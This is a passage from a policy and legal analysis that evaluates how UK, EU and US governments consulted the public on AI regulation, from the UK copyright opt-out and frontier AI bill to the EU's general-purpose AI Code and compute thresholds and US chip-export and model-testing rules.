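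According to a progress statement that ministers published in December 2025, 88% of the 10,110 responses submitted through the online portal favoured licensing in all cases, and 3% favoured the government's preferred option. These percentages do not measure public opinion, since people chose whether to respond and many used a template, but they do show that the government had failed to persuade the people its opt-out was supposed to protect.

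The UK government says officials read every response individually, and its published reasons suggest that they also considered the arguments. Creative workers thought that an opt-out would be impractical and that an exception would reduce the value of their work. Some AI companies and researchers objected that option 3 would be stricter than the rules in other countries and so would not attract developers to Britain. The government had presented option 3 as a balance between the two sides, and each side gave a reason to think it would fail. Those reasons were far more useful to ministers than the 88%, and ministers would have needed to answer them even if only a dozen people had raised them.

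### What the reversal proves

On 18 March 2026 the government announced that a broad exception with an opt-out was no longer its preferred way forward. It cited the strong views in the consultation, the gaps in the evidence, and rapid change in the AI sector and abroad. It did not choose another option, but committed to gathering more evidence and considering alternatives.

This is good evidence against Kidron's charge, though not conclusive. A minister with a closed mind in December 2024 might still have changed position later under pressure, and the pressure was heavy. While the consultation was still open, members of the Lords began using the data bill to demand that AI developers disclose the works they trained on. The Lords voted for versions of Kidron's amendments several times, and the Commons rejected them. Well-known musicians and writers campaigned throughout. The government ended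 the dispute in June 2025 by accepting duties to publish the economic assessment and a report on copyright within nine months.

The effect of the responses cannot be separated from the effect of the campaign. The consultation gave the campaigners a published proposal to attack and a count of the people who agreed with them. Parliament then obliged the government to produce the economic evidence, which the consultation had not done. None of this would have happened if ministers had settled the policy in private with the AI companies, and to that extent the process worked. But it was slow. The Cabinet Office recommends that departments reply within 12 weeks, and for more than a year songwriters and developers did not know whether the exception was coming.

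The consultation was therefore probably lawful, because it asked an open enough question, allowed adequate time and had a real effect on the outcome. However, the government overstated its evidence and misinformed people about what their answers could change.

### The 2023 white paper

The Conservative government published the white paper *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* on 29 March 2023 and took comments on it for 12 weeks, until 21 June. The government proposed that existing regulators should apply five principles, including safety and transparency, without new legislation. It received 409 written responses, and officials also spoke to 364 people at workshops and meetings.

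The proposal was well developed by then, because the government had asked for views on an outline in the summer of 2022. In 2023 it said it would issue the principles to regulators whether or not it later put them into law, which left little doubt about the basic approach. The approach to frontier AI was less settled. The government wrote that regulating foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products are built, would be premature, but it asked three questions about them. One was whether measuring the computing power used in training could help to govern them, an idea that became central to later AI laws elsewhere.

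In its reply on 6 February 2024, the government kept the five principles and its reliance on existing regulators. It promised £10 million to help the regulators and asked the main ones to publish their plans by the end of April. Its biggest change was to accept that developers of the most capable models would probably need binding requirements at some point, and it set out what might justify them.

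The responses may have contributed to that change, but ministers would probably have changed their position on frontier models without them. OpenAI had released GPT-4 two weeks before the consultation opened, and by the summer leading researchers were warning publicly about extreme risks. In November the government held an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park and set up what is now the AI Security Institute. The government's reply to the consultation took 33 weeks, nearly three times the recommended period.

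A legal challenge would have had little chance. The white paper bound no company and took nothing away from anyone, so under *Eveleigh* it was arguably not the kind of consultation to which the Gunning principles apply. If they did apply, the government probably met them, because it allowed 12 weeks for responses, published an impact assessment and replied to each group of questions. Companies that disliked the white paper's principles had no rule to complain about, and people who wanted stricter rules could complain only that the government had declined to make any.

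However, the exercise cannot replace consultation on a frontier AI law. A recent consultation sometimes justifies a shorter second one, but only on the points it covered. In 2023 the government asked for general ideas on governing foundation models. It did not ask whether developers should have to get a licence, submit to independent testing or report incidents, and it could not have asked about the cyber abilities of later models.

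### The frontier AI bill that nobody has seen

In its 2024 manifesto Labour promised binding regulation for "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The King's Speech that July was more cautious, committing the government to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". Ministers said during the year that they would consult on their proposals. In its copyright paper that December, the government repeated its commitment to legislate, arguing that the new requirements would give developers more certainty and strengthen public trust. It has not published a draft bill or a consultation paper on that legislation.

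A legitimate expectation requires a clear and unqualified promise. The promise to legislate, at least as worded in the King's Speech, was plainly too vague. The promise to consult was clearer, but it depended on the government having proposals to consult on. In the Greenpeace case, ministers had already made the decision they had promised to consult on. Here, ministers have not introduced the bill, so they have not yet broken their promise.

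Parliamentary privilege would be a second obstacle, as it was in the referendum and farmers' cases. The 2024 promise therefore probably created no legally enforceable expectation, although no court has decided the point.

The promise would carry more weight if ministers imposed the new duties on frontier developers through regulations instead of a bill. Ministers could not then rely on parliamentary privilege in the same way, and a claimant could argue that the promise concerned the substance of the duties, whatever their legal form. The government would reply that it had spoken only of a bill and that policy had since changed. The claim would be arguable, but weaker than Greenpeace's.

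Ministers may not have had proposals definite enough to publish. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, reported in October that the government was struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should cover. A department in that position cannot hold a consultation that meets the *Gunning* standard, but it can issue a call for evidence with open questions. The department had more than two years to do so.

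The delay has left one important argument untested. Constantin reported that the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, objects to compulsory testing because Britain might lose access to the newest models. The government made much the same argument against compulsory copyright licensing in 2024, and later found that it had little evidence on the economic effects. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the US, and 11% in the EU. Those figures could support Reynolds, since the EU has the stricter AI law, but they could also mean that most models arrive on time even under strict rules. People could have debated this properly if ministers had put the figures in a consultation paper beside the proposed testing duty.

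### New AI powers in a cyber bill

On 12 October 2026, ministers said in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that they would explore using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which had been before Parliament since November 2025, to deal with AI risks. On the same day Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, promised to "legislate wherever necessary", which is too general to create any expectation. The government tabled its new clause a week later.

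Accounts of the clause differ. Telecompaper describes it as a measure for learning from AI cyber incidents. According to Smith, who opposes it, ministers would gain broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models and penalise those that refuse. A developer could be covered as a critical supplier if, for example, an energy company used its model. If Smith is right, ministers could impose something close to the testing duty that Reynolds rejected seven weeks later. In a consultation paper, the government would have had to explain which reading was correct, and companies and campaigners could have pointed out the unclear wording before the clause reached the Lords.

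The government tabled the clause at the last stage for substantive amendments. Smith expected 26 October to be the only real chance to scrutinise it in either House, but MPs also considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, as Business Quarter reported, and the bill then had to return to the Lords. Members of the public had no formal opportunity to comment on it, because the Commons committee that takes written evidence on a bill had already finished.

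This process does badly on the six questions. No law required ministers to consult before tabling the clause, and no court could review their decision not to. The text came one week after the announcement, and the government published no options and did not invite comments. Its best defence is that the clause only creates a power, and that ministers will consult before using that power to make regulations.

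The government has promised only industry a later consultation on the regulations, and a legal challenge is most likely to succeed at that stage. If ministers made the regulations without consulting industry, a developer could rely on a recent and specific promise about secondary legislation, which is a much firmer basis than the 2024 promise about a bill. A patients' group could not easily rely on the same promise. It would need a duty in the Act, like the one that decided the pandemic case on children's social care.

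### What the Commons committee can and cannot replace

MPs have done some of the work that a government consultation would have done. *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), from the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, describes the committee's first hearing, on 13 October. Former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic explained the safety concerns that had led them to leave. Representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind then had to respond to that evidence, and the AI Security Institute appeared with senior officials. Few consultations let critics and companies answer each other so directly. The committee also said it would assess the protections proposed for the cyber bill.

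The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee agreed its report, *Guardrails for growth*, four weeks later and published it on 18 November. The report identified ten gaps in British law and practice, including the lack of incident reporting, the lack of a power to halt deployment, weak controls on how companies use models internally before release, inadequate routes to compensation and too little protection for whistleblowers. The committee thought Britain might need to combine five approaches, including a legal duty on developers to prevent harm and an international convention. Its evidence is public, so anyone can compare it with the conclusions.

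The committee could not consult on the government's proposals, because the government had published none beyond the cyber clause. It also heard mainly from people who know the industry. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published in September, describes others who have something to tell ministers, including prisoners whom AI systems profile in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people, and workers whom AI systems flag for discipline without reasonable cause. Many of these systems are not frontier models, but the Joint Committee's complaint that developers can pass liability on to the organisations that use their products applies to frontier models too.

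Ministers could turn the business committee's ten gaps into a consultation within a few weeks, giving their preferred answer to each and the alternatives they had rejected. The first gap is the lack of a definition of the harms and risks that society should accept. Engineers can estimate how likely a model is to help someone attack a water supply, but the people who drink the water are entitled to an opinion on what likelihood is acceptable, and no British government has yet asked them for it.

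## The EU consultations tested

The European Commission already had a frontier AI law to carry out while British ministers were debating whether to have one. The AI Act required developers of general-purpose AI models to start complying on 2 August 2025, but legislators had left much of the detail for later documents. The Commission's AI Office had about a year to produce them. It asked for views several times during that work, and anyone can compare its drafts with the final texts. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the Act itself, after a much more limited consultation.

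### Writing a code with a thousand people

Article 56 of the Act did not require the AI Office to involve the public in writing the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, but on 30 July 2024 the Office invited companies, academics and civil society groups to apply to take part, and put a set of questions to the public. Applicants had until 25 August, according to *An introduction to Codes of Practice for the AI Act*, a guide on the EU Artificial Intelligence Act website. This gave them less than four weeks, during the summer holidays. The public had until 18 September to answer the questions, and the Office received nearly 430 replies.

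Nearly 1,000 people attended the opening plenary on 30 September, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. The Office divided the work among four groups covering transparency and copyright, the assessment of systemic risks, technical ways to reduce those risks, and how developers govern themselves. It appointed 13 independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs to run the groups and write the text, so the companies the Code was meant for did not draft it. Participants could comment on three drafts, in meetings or in writing.

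| Draft | Published | Comments due | Days allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 14 November 2024 | 28 November 2024 | 14 |
| Second | 19 December 2024 | 15 January 2025 | 27 |
| Third | 11 March 2025 | 30 March 2025 | 19 |
| Final | 10 July 2025 | No further comments | 0 |

The process started early enough, since people could comment before the chairs had written anything, but the three deadlines were tight. Participants had 60 days in total, the period that American presidents have recommended for a single proposed rule. The European Commission scheduled the working groups' discussion of the first draft for 18 to 21 November and the plenary for 22 November, so an organisation that wanted to hear the discussion before replying had six days left. The period for the second draft included Christmas and New Year. The patients' charity in the Frontier Model Office's timetable needed 11 weeks to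 consult its members, so it would have missed every deadline.

The Partnership on AI, a large non-profit that brings together AI companies and civil society groups, was able to contribute to all four working groups. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) reports that some people praised the process as inclusive but said its speed and the technical knowledge it required were barriers. The Office opened the process to a wide range of people but ran it at a pace that suited full-time policy staff.

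The pace also affected how well the chairs could consider the replies. The second draft was published three weeks after the deadline for comments on the first. In the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), the chairs acknowledged that they had concentrated on clarifying the text and adding essential details because they had so little time.

### Separate meetings for developers

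The chairs also met separately with companies that provide general-purpose models. They based the first draft partly on a workshop for these companies and later offered them further workshops. After the third draft, the European Commission (2025) announced that the chairs planned to invite civil society organisations to discussions as well.

In April 2025 two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, published an investigation based on interviews and lobbying papers. They concluded that technology companies had "enjoyed structural advantages" and had weakened the rules, as Euronews (2025) reported. In *Coded for Privileged Access*, Corporate Europe Observatory quotes a confidential paper in which Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach". The US mission to the EU also wrote to the Commission objecting to the Code.

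Separate technical meetings are easy to defend, because only a developer can tell the chairs how long a test takes on its own model or which records it keeps. But a publisher or a safety researcher cannot answer an argument made in a confidential paper. The chairs could have published what they learned from the companies, as the Frontier Model Office planned to do with the laboratories' cost estimates, and asked the other participants to check it.

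The last three months are harder to defend. After comments on the third draft closed on 30 March, the Commission published no further draft until it released the final Code 102 days later. In June, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) complained in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission was giving a few leading American companies privileged access in the final stage. Other participants had no current text to comment on. Lack of time was a weak excuse, because the Commission had already missed the Act's 2 May deadline for the Code, and two weeks of comments on a fourth draft would have added little to a ten-week delay.

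The campaigners also alleged that the consultancies the Commission had hired to support the drafting had conflicts of interest, and announced a complaint to the European Ombudsman (Kroet, 2025, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*). *Dawn* reported that EU officials denied that industry pressure had weakened the Code.

### What changed after the third draft

The claim that companies weakened the Code can be partly tested by comparing the final Code with the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the last version that everyone had a chance to comment on. The two differ in several ways.

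| Subject | Third draft | Final Code |
|---|---|---|
| Commitments on safety and security | 16 | 10, after the chairs merged several |
| Risks every developer of the most advanced models must assess | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; harmful manipulation | The same four |
| Wider risks, such as those to fundamental rights | A list for developers to consider | Developers work through the types of risk, including risks to fundamental rights, and decide which are systemic |
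| Training data collected by someone else | Developers make reasonable efforts to find out whether the collector respected copyright holders' opt-outs | No such measure |
| Output that infringes copyright | Developers make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk | Developers use technical safeguards to prevent it |
| Staff who raise concerns | A separate commitment not to retaliate | One element of a measure on risk culture |

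The number of commitments fell from 16 to ten, but this is poor evidence of weakening because most of the content survived in the merged commitments. The change on fundamental rights went against the companies. In March, Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act complained that the third draft made too many fundamental rights assessments voluntary, and the final text partly addressed their complaint.

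Copyright holders had the strongest grievance. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) counts five copyright measures in the final Code, down from six in the third draft. The third draft would have required developers using another firm's dataset to make some effort to check how the firm had collected it, for example whether it had ignored a photographer's block on AI crawlers. The final Code has no such requirement. Associations of authors, publishers and musicians complained that the results did not address their main concerns, even though they had taken part in detail.

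The chairs may have had a good reason to drop the measure, perhaps because a buyer can rarely trace how someone else gathered billions of files. But they did not answer comments one by one, so the photographer cannot tell whether an argument persuaded them or they gave way to pressure. An American agency that dropped a safeguard after receiving significant comments supporting it would have to explain why in the final rule.

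The companies did not get everything they wanted either. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Code, but Meta refused, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament AI Act working group co-chairs endorsed general-purpose AI code* records that the two leaders of the Parliament's working group on the Act supported the final text.

The Code's drafting was therefore more open than any British exercise on frontier AI, but rushed in the middle and one-sided at the end. An English court would probably not have required another round of consultation on the final text, since it was not fundamentally different from the third draft. But the court might well have objected to the Commission continuing to hear from one side after the others could no longer comment.

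### A threshold that moved tenfold

The Code is useful only if developers know whether the rules apply to them. The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of tasks, which is hard to apply to a particular model. The Commission decided to issue guidelines and consulted on them, although Article 96 did not require consultation. The European Commission's *Commission seeks input to clarify rules for general-purpose AI models* (2025) called the consultation "targeted" but invited all interested stakeholders to respond. They had 30 days, from 22 April to 22 May 2025.

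The AI Office gave respondents a good deal of information about its proposal. In the European Commission's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025), it proposed to presume that a model was general-purpose if it could generate text or images and had been trained with more than 10²² floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). It explained how it had chosen this threshold and showed its calculations in an annex. It also acknowledged that computing power was an imperfect measure and said it expected the threshold to change as the technology developed.

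The number came from a passage in the Act's preamble, which treats models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, as general. Parameters are the values that a model learns during training. The legislators had not said how much data was large. A common rule of thumb puts the computing power needed to train a language model at about six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens, the fragments of words in the training data. For a model with a billion parameters, 10²² operations correspond to about 1.7 trillion tokens:

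10²² ÷ (6 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.7 × 10¹²

On 18 July the Commission published final guidelines that raised the threshold tenfold to 10²³ (SCL, *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act*, 2025). The Commission still derived the number from a model with a billion parameters, but now assumed roughly 17 trillion tokens. So it had changed a factual estimate while keeping the same policy. Outsiders can correct such an estimate only if they can see how officials made it, and in the legal aid case solicitors could not see this.

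Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two texts, identifies other changes. The Commission dropped the idea of a legal presumption and now treats the threshold as an "indicative criterion". It also gave more examples of the models it had examined and said developers must estimate their computing power to within 30%.

The higher threshold mainly helps universities and small companies whose models fall between the two figures. Frontier developers are far above both, and the Act separately presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations. They gained more from a change in how the guidelines treat improvements to an existing model. The AI Office's consultation paper proposed to presume that a developer that modified one of its own models using more than about 3 × 10²⁴ operations had created a distinct model, which needed its own systemic risk assessment. A laboratory that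 trained a model with 6 × 10²⁵ operations and then used another 6 × 10²⁴ to teach it to reason better would have exceeded that figure. Under the final guidelines, the result is still the same model, because the computing test for modifications applies only to other companies that adapt it. The laboratory still has to assess risks throughout the model's life.

A few points in the final guidelines had barely appeared in the consultation paper. The Commission wrote that developers may have to notify it of a model with systemic risk before they finish training it, and that companies outside the Code may receive more requests for information. Nobody had a proper chance to comment on the second point, which matters to Meta because it has not signed the Code. Developers also got the guidelines only 15 days before the rules took effect, although the Commission could not enforce the rules until August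 2026.

The tenfold change is strong evidence that the AI Office had an open mind about the number. It is weaker evidence that the responses caused the change, because the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's research service, was working on the scientific evidence at the same time. This was still the best of the EU consultations, because the Office showed people a specific proposal with its arithmetic and then changed both the number and the rules around it. A charity might have needed more than 30 days to respond, but the question of how to count arithmetic operations concerned developers most.

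### Procedures for investigations, and updates to the rules

On 12 October 2026 the Commission published draft rules for some of its investigations under the Act and invited comments until 9 November. The draft covers AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, such as a frontier developer's assistant, and AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. It does not cover cases about a model itself, although Article 101 of the Act also requires the Commission to make procedural rules for fining model developers.

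Under the EU draft described in Rijo (2026), *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, the Commission would have five years to fine a company. Any of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years. A company under investigation could see the evidence in the Commission's file only through outside advisers.

Four weeks is a reasonable time to comment on a ten-page procedural text that mostly concerns companies with legal departments. However, the draft's four introductory paragraphs give little reasoning. It would be easier to object to the six steps if the Commission had explained why five years without restarts would not be enough. The Commission plans to adopt the rules by the end of 2026, which leaves it at most 52 days after the deadline to read the comments and revise the text. The West Midlands policing case showed that a tight timetable does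 not prove a decision has already been made, and the Commission can still show that it is open to comments by changing the text or explaining why it has not.

The Commission expects to revise its guidelines as the technology changes, and the Act requires the AI Office to encourage updates to the Code where appropriate. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have held a public consultation on revising the Code or either of the compute thresholds. It did consult in 2026 on draft guidelines for AI transparency and for classifying high-risk systems, according to Osborne Clarke's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). Someone who thinks the newest models have made the Code outdated can write to the AI Office but has no draft to comment on.

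### The Digital Omnibus

The AI Act also regulates "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Those rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the technical standards companies needed to comply were late. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments to delay the high-risk rules and loosen several others. Some of the amendments directly concerned frontier developers. They would put the AI Office in sole charge of supervising systems that developers build on their own models, and remove the Commission's power to make a code of practice valid throughout the EU.

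The EU treaties required the Commission to consult widely on this legislative proposal, but it gave people a much fuller chance to comment on the Code and the guidelines.

In its explanatory memorandum, the European Commission listed what it had done:

- three consultations in spring and summer 2025, on AI adoption, cybersecurity and data, each with questions about simplifying the rules (718 responses in total)
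- a four-week call for evidence on the whole digital package, from 16 September to 14 October (513 responses)
- a survey of small businesses (106 responses)
- a "reality check", at which participants described their experience of the rules
- many private meetings.

None of these gave the public the amendments to comment on. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service, reports that the call for evidence mentioned smooth application of the AI Act, the needs of medium-sized companies and the Act's fit with other laws. Consultees could guess from this that the Commission might delay the high-risk rules, and many did. Business groups asked for a new timetable and civil society groups opposed one. It would have been harder to guess that the Commission would stop requiring companies to register systems they had themselves judged not to be high-risk.

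EDRi (2025), a network of more than 60 digital rights groups, replied on the final day of the call. The Commission published the proposal 36 days later. It therefore drafted the law after gathering information, but without the second round of consultation on its preferred options that the Ombudsman wants.

The Commission also did not carry out an impact assessment. It described the amendments as technical and wrote that there were "no policy options that could meaningfully be tested and compared". Niestadt points out that, under its own toolbox, the Commission should assess the impact when it has a choice between options. The legislators soon showed that there were alternatives an impact assessment could have compared. The Commission had tied the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards, and the Parliament and the Council replaced this with fixed dates in December 2027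 and August 2028. They also kept the registration duty in a simplified form.

The Commission published a staff analysis estimating that the changes to the AI Act could save up to €429.5 million a year. More than half of that, €222.75 million, came from ending companies' duty to make sure their staff understand AI. The figures appeared with the proposal, so consultees could not question them beforehand, and they measured the savings to companies better than the harm to people the delayed rules would have protected.

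Lawyers and campaigners criticised the procedure. Francine Cunningham of the law firm Bird & Bird told Euronews (2025) that the omnibus process bypassed the usual impact assessments and consultations. In EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), nine organisations objected that the Commission had relied heavily on reality checks with industry and made little use of the Act's advisory forum. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl attributed the package largely to lobbying by technology companies, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU*. The influence of lobbying is difficult to establish, because the late standards would have been a reason to delay the rules even without it.

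The Commission's best defence is that it had little time, but that only justifies rushing the delay to the high-risk rules. If it had spent a year on an impact assessment, those rules would have started before companies had the standards. It could have proposed a short law that moved the dates, and consulted properly on staff training, registration and the AI Office's powers. The Commission also justified skipping the assessment by calling the changes technical, not by citing urgency.

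The legislators added a ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. EDRi and its partners accepted that the harm was real but thought the ban was rushed. They pointed out that the Act already had a procedure for reviewing its list of banned practices.

The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline for the high-risk rules. Its consultation was the weakest of the EU exercises. It gave people no proposal to comment on, which in Britain would have been a serious flaw in a consultation on regulations. Nobody appears to have complained to the Ombudsman about it. She found maladministration in another "Omnibus" case, on companies' sustainability duties, where the Commission had omitted similar steps. The usual two-year limit would allow a complaint about the AI proposal until about November 2027.

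## The US consultations tested

The European Commission published drafts of its Code even while companies were lobbying over them, but US officials have not always published drafts. Since 2024, the federal government has taken five main actions on frontier AI and the chips it depends on.

| Federal action | Time for public comments | When people could comment | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
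| Proposed reporting rule, September 2024 | 30 days | Before any rule existed | Never made final |
| Request for ideas for the AI Action Plan, February 2025 | 37 days | Before any plan existed | Plan published in July 2025 |
| AI Diffusion rule, January 2025 | 120 days | After the rule took effect | Mostly repealed |
| Rule on remote access to chips, November 2026 | 61 days | From the day the rule took effect | In force, comments open |
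| Testing framework under Executive Order 14409, August 2026 | None | Never | Complete, apparently still unpublished |

The two longest comment periods came after the rules had taken effect.

### A reporting rule for up to 15 companies

In October 2023 President Joe Biden ordered the Commerce Department to make developers of the most powerful models report on them. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published a proposed rule on 11 September 2024 and took comments until 11 October. The rule would have required quarterly reports from any company planning to acquire a very large computing cluster or to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. BIS would then have asked how the company trained the model, how it protected the model's weights (the values a model learns in training) and what its safety tests had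 found.

BIS relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the government demand information from industry. The Act replaces section 553 with its own procedure, under which an agency must normally allow at least 30 days for comments and answer them in writing when it publishes the final rule. BIS allowed the legal minimum of 30 days, half the 60 that American presidents have recommended since 1993.

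Thirty days was probably enough for the companies concerned. BIS expected no more than 15 of them to exceed the thresholds, and it had already made developers answer a survey that January. It published the full text with an estimate of the workload, about 5,000 hours a year, and asked specifically about the quarterly schedule, the thresholds and the safe storage of company secrets. But it took the main threshold, 10²⁶, from Biden's order, which did not explain the figure, so critics had no calculation to check. The EU's AI Office gave people much more information when it consulted on its own threshold.

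The Congressional Research Service notes that Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. BIS never issued a final rule, so the commenters never learned what it made of their arguments. A change of president can therefore end a properly run consultation before the agency responds to comments.

### Ten thousand ideas for the AI Action Plan

Trump ordered his advisers to write a plan for keeping the United States dominant in AI. The White House science office asked the public for ideas on 6 February 2025 and closed the request on 15 March. It received 10,068 comments and published them in April. No law required it to consult the public, because the plan would not bind any company.

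The office put forward no proposal. It listed about 20 topics, from chips and energy to export controls and intellectual property, and invited people to write up to 15 pages on any of them. Under *Eveleigh*, an English court would probably treat this as information gathering. Trump had already settled the aim, so the office was not asking whether the government should slow AI development. Everything else was open, and people far beyond the industry responded. More than 400 actors, directors and musicians, for example, signed a letter opposing any weakening of copyright for the benefit of AI companies.

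The White House published the plan on 23 July 2025, with more than 90 proposed actions. It is hard to tell how much the comments shaped it, but some actions match companies' requests. Anthropic had asked the government to strengthen its ability to test models for national security risks, and the plan assigned that testing to a centre in the Commerce Department. OpenAI had asked for protection from state AI laws, and under the plan, agencies would consider a state's AI rules when awarding funding. The plan made no recommendation on copyright, on which OpenAI and the actors had taken opposite sides.

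These matches do not prove that the comments had any influence. The government had been testing models since 2024, and Republicans already disliked state AI laws. The science office had told commenters that officials might reuse their words without attribution, and it published no account of which arguments had persuaded officials. Even a careful comparison of the comments with the plan could therefore show only that some commenters got what they wanted. A summary like those the European Commission publishes would have told commenters more, and a second consultation on a draft plan would have let them object to specific actions.

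### The AI Diffusion rule

One week before Biden left office, BIS issued a rule on who could buy advanced AI chips. About 18 close allies could buy them fairly freely, China and other countries under US arms embargoes remained largely cut off, and most other countries faced limits on how many they could buy. The rule also required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced models whose developers keep the weights private.

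BIS issued this as an interim final rule. Export controls are exempt from section 553, so BIS did not have to invite comments, but it accepted them for 120 days, until 15 May 2025. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, companies had to start complying with most of the rule on the same day. BIS could not be expected to read the comments and change the rule before then. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chipmakers, complained that the government had rushed out a major change without meaningful input from industry.

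On 13 May, two days before the comment deadline, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) recounts that industry, allies and trading partners had protested about the rule for months. Those who protested directly to ministers and officials therefore got a result before the comment period ended.

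The withdrawal was also badly handled. BIS announced it would stop enforcing the rule but left the text in the regulations for 18 months. Some of that text repeated older controls, and exporters could not tell which parts still applied. BIS had to issue guidance on 31 May 2026 confirming that its 2023 restrictions on Chinese-owned companies outside China remained in force, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, repealing a rule normally takes the same steps as making one, and a proposal to repeal this rule would have revealed the confusion early. But the export exemption also covered the repeal, so BIS did not have to publish a proposal.

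### Chips that stay abroad

BIS formally repealed most of the Diffusion rule, including the licence requirement for model weights, in the next interim final rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026. It did not ask for comments first.

The new rule's main purpose is to stop Chinese companies from getting around the chip controls by renting computing power in other countries. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre that will supply large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. BIS also added licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American buyers.

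This reversed much of a long-standing official position. BIS had advised in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that selling computing power over the internet was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. Companies had built data centres and signed contracts on that basis. The software trade association BSA wrote in December 2023 comments that it understood BIS to be considering restrictions on remote access. BIS therefore could have published a draft during the nearly three years that followed.

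The 61-day comment period is long enough, although it includes Thanksgiving, Christmas and New Year. Anyone can comment until 19 January 2027, but data centres that were already serving the restricted companies must obtain a licence by 17 February, 29 days later, or face possible export restrictions. An operator that thinks BIS set the threshold too low cannot safely wait for BIS to respond to its comment before it applies for a licence or drops those customers.

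It is also unclear who will weigh the comments. Companies are sending them to BIS, but BIS (2026) described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. An English judge would want to know whether the important objections had reached the people with the power to change the rule, though the export exemption makes review by an American court unlikely.

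### How the testing framework took shape

Commenters on the chip rules could at least read them. The government has not published its framework for testing frontier models before release.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. Around the end of that month, White House officials briefed executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on their early plans, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Reuters' *White House briefs AI firms on plans for model review* (2026) reports that on 19 May the National Cyber Director's office briefed a slightly wider group, which included Reflection AI, a smaller developer. Under the draft order at that time, developers would have offered the government access 90 days before a public launch, according to The Next Web's *Trump to sign an AI oversight order this week*.

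Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June with a period of "up to 30 days" before developers release a model to other trusted partners. The government has not explained the change. The companies may have objected to a three-month delay, or officials may have found that they could test a model faster. Researchers who thought 30 days was too short had no official draft to comment on.

The text in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days, until 1 August, to do two things:

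- **Set a classified threshold.** The NSA's director determines what test result makes a model "covered". Officials share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".
- **Design a voluntary framework "with AI developers".** Developers would be able to ask whether a model is covered, give the government access to it, and help choose the trusted partners that receive it early.

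For the second task, Trump told officials to work with developers and mentioned no one else. The hospitals, banks and utilities that the framework is supposed to protect could take part only if officials chose to invite them.

In late July the National Cyber Director's office sent a draft to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which jointly submitted edits, according to Data Privacy + Security Insider. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* also reports that the three companies gave feedback on a draft. Semafor's sources dispute this at least in part, saying that AI firms including those three had not seen details of the framework before a meeting on 4 August (*White House silent on public release of its AI framework*). Both accounts could be true if the companies edited an early draft but had not seen the finished text. If the reports of joint edits are accurate, three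 competitors helped to write terms that will also affect their smaller rivals.

On 3 August the White House announced that it had finished on time. The next day officials went through the framework with companies including Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft, and said they would not publish it. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that those who attended agreed to the arrangement.

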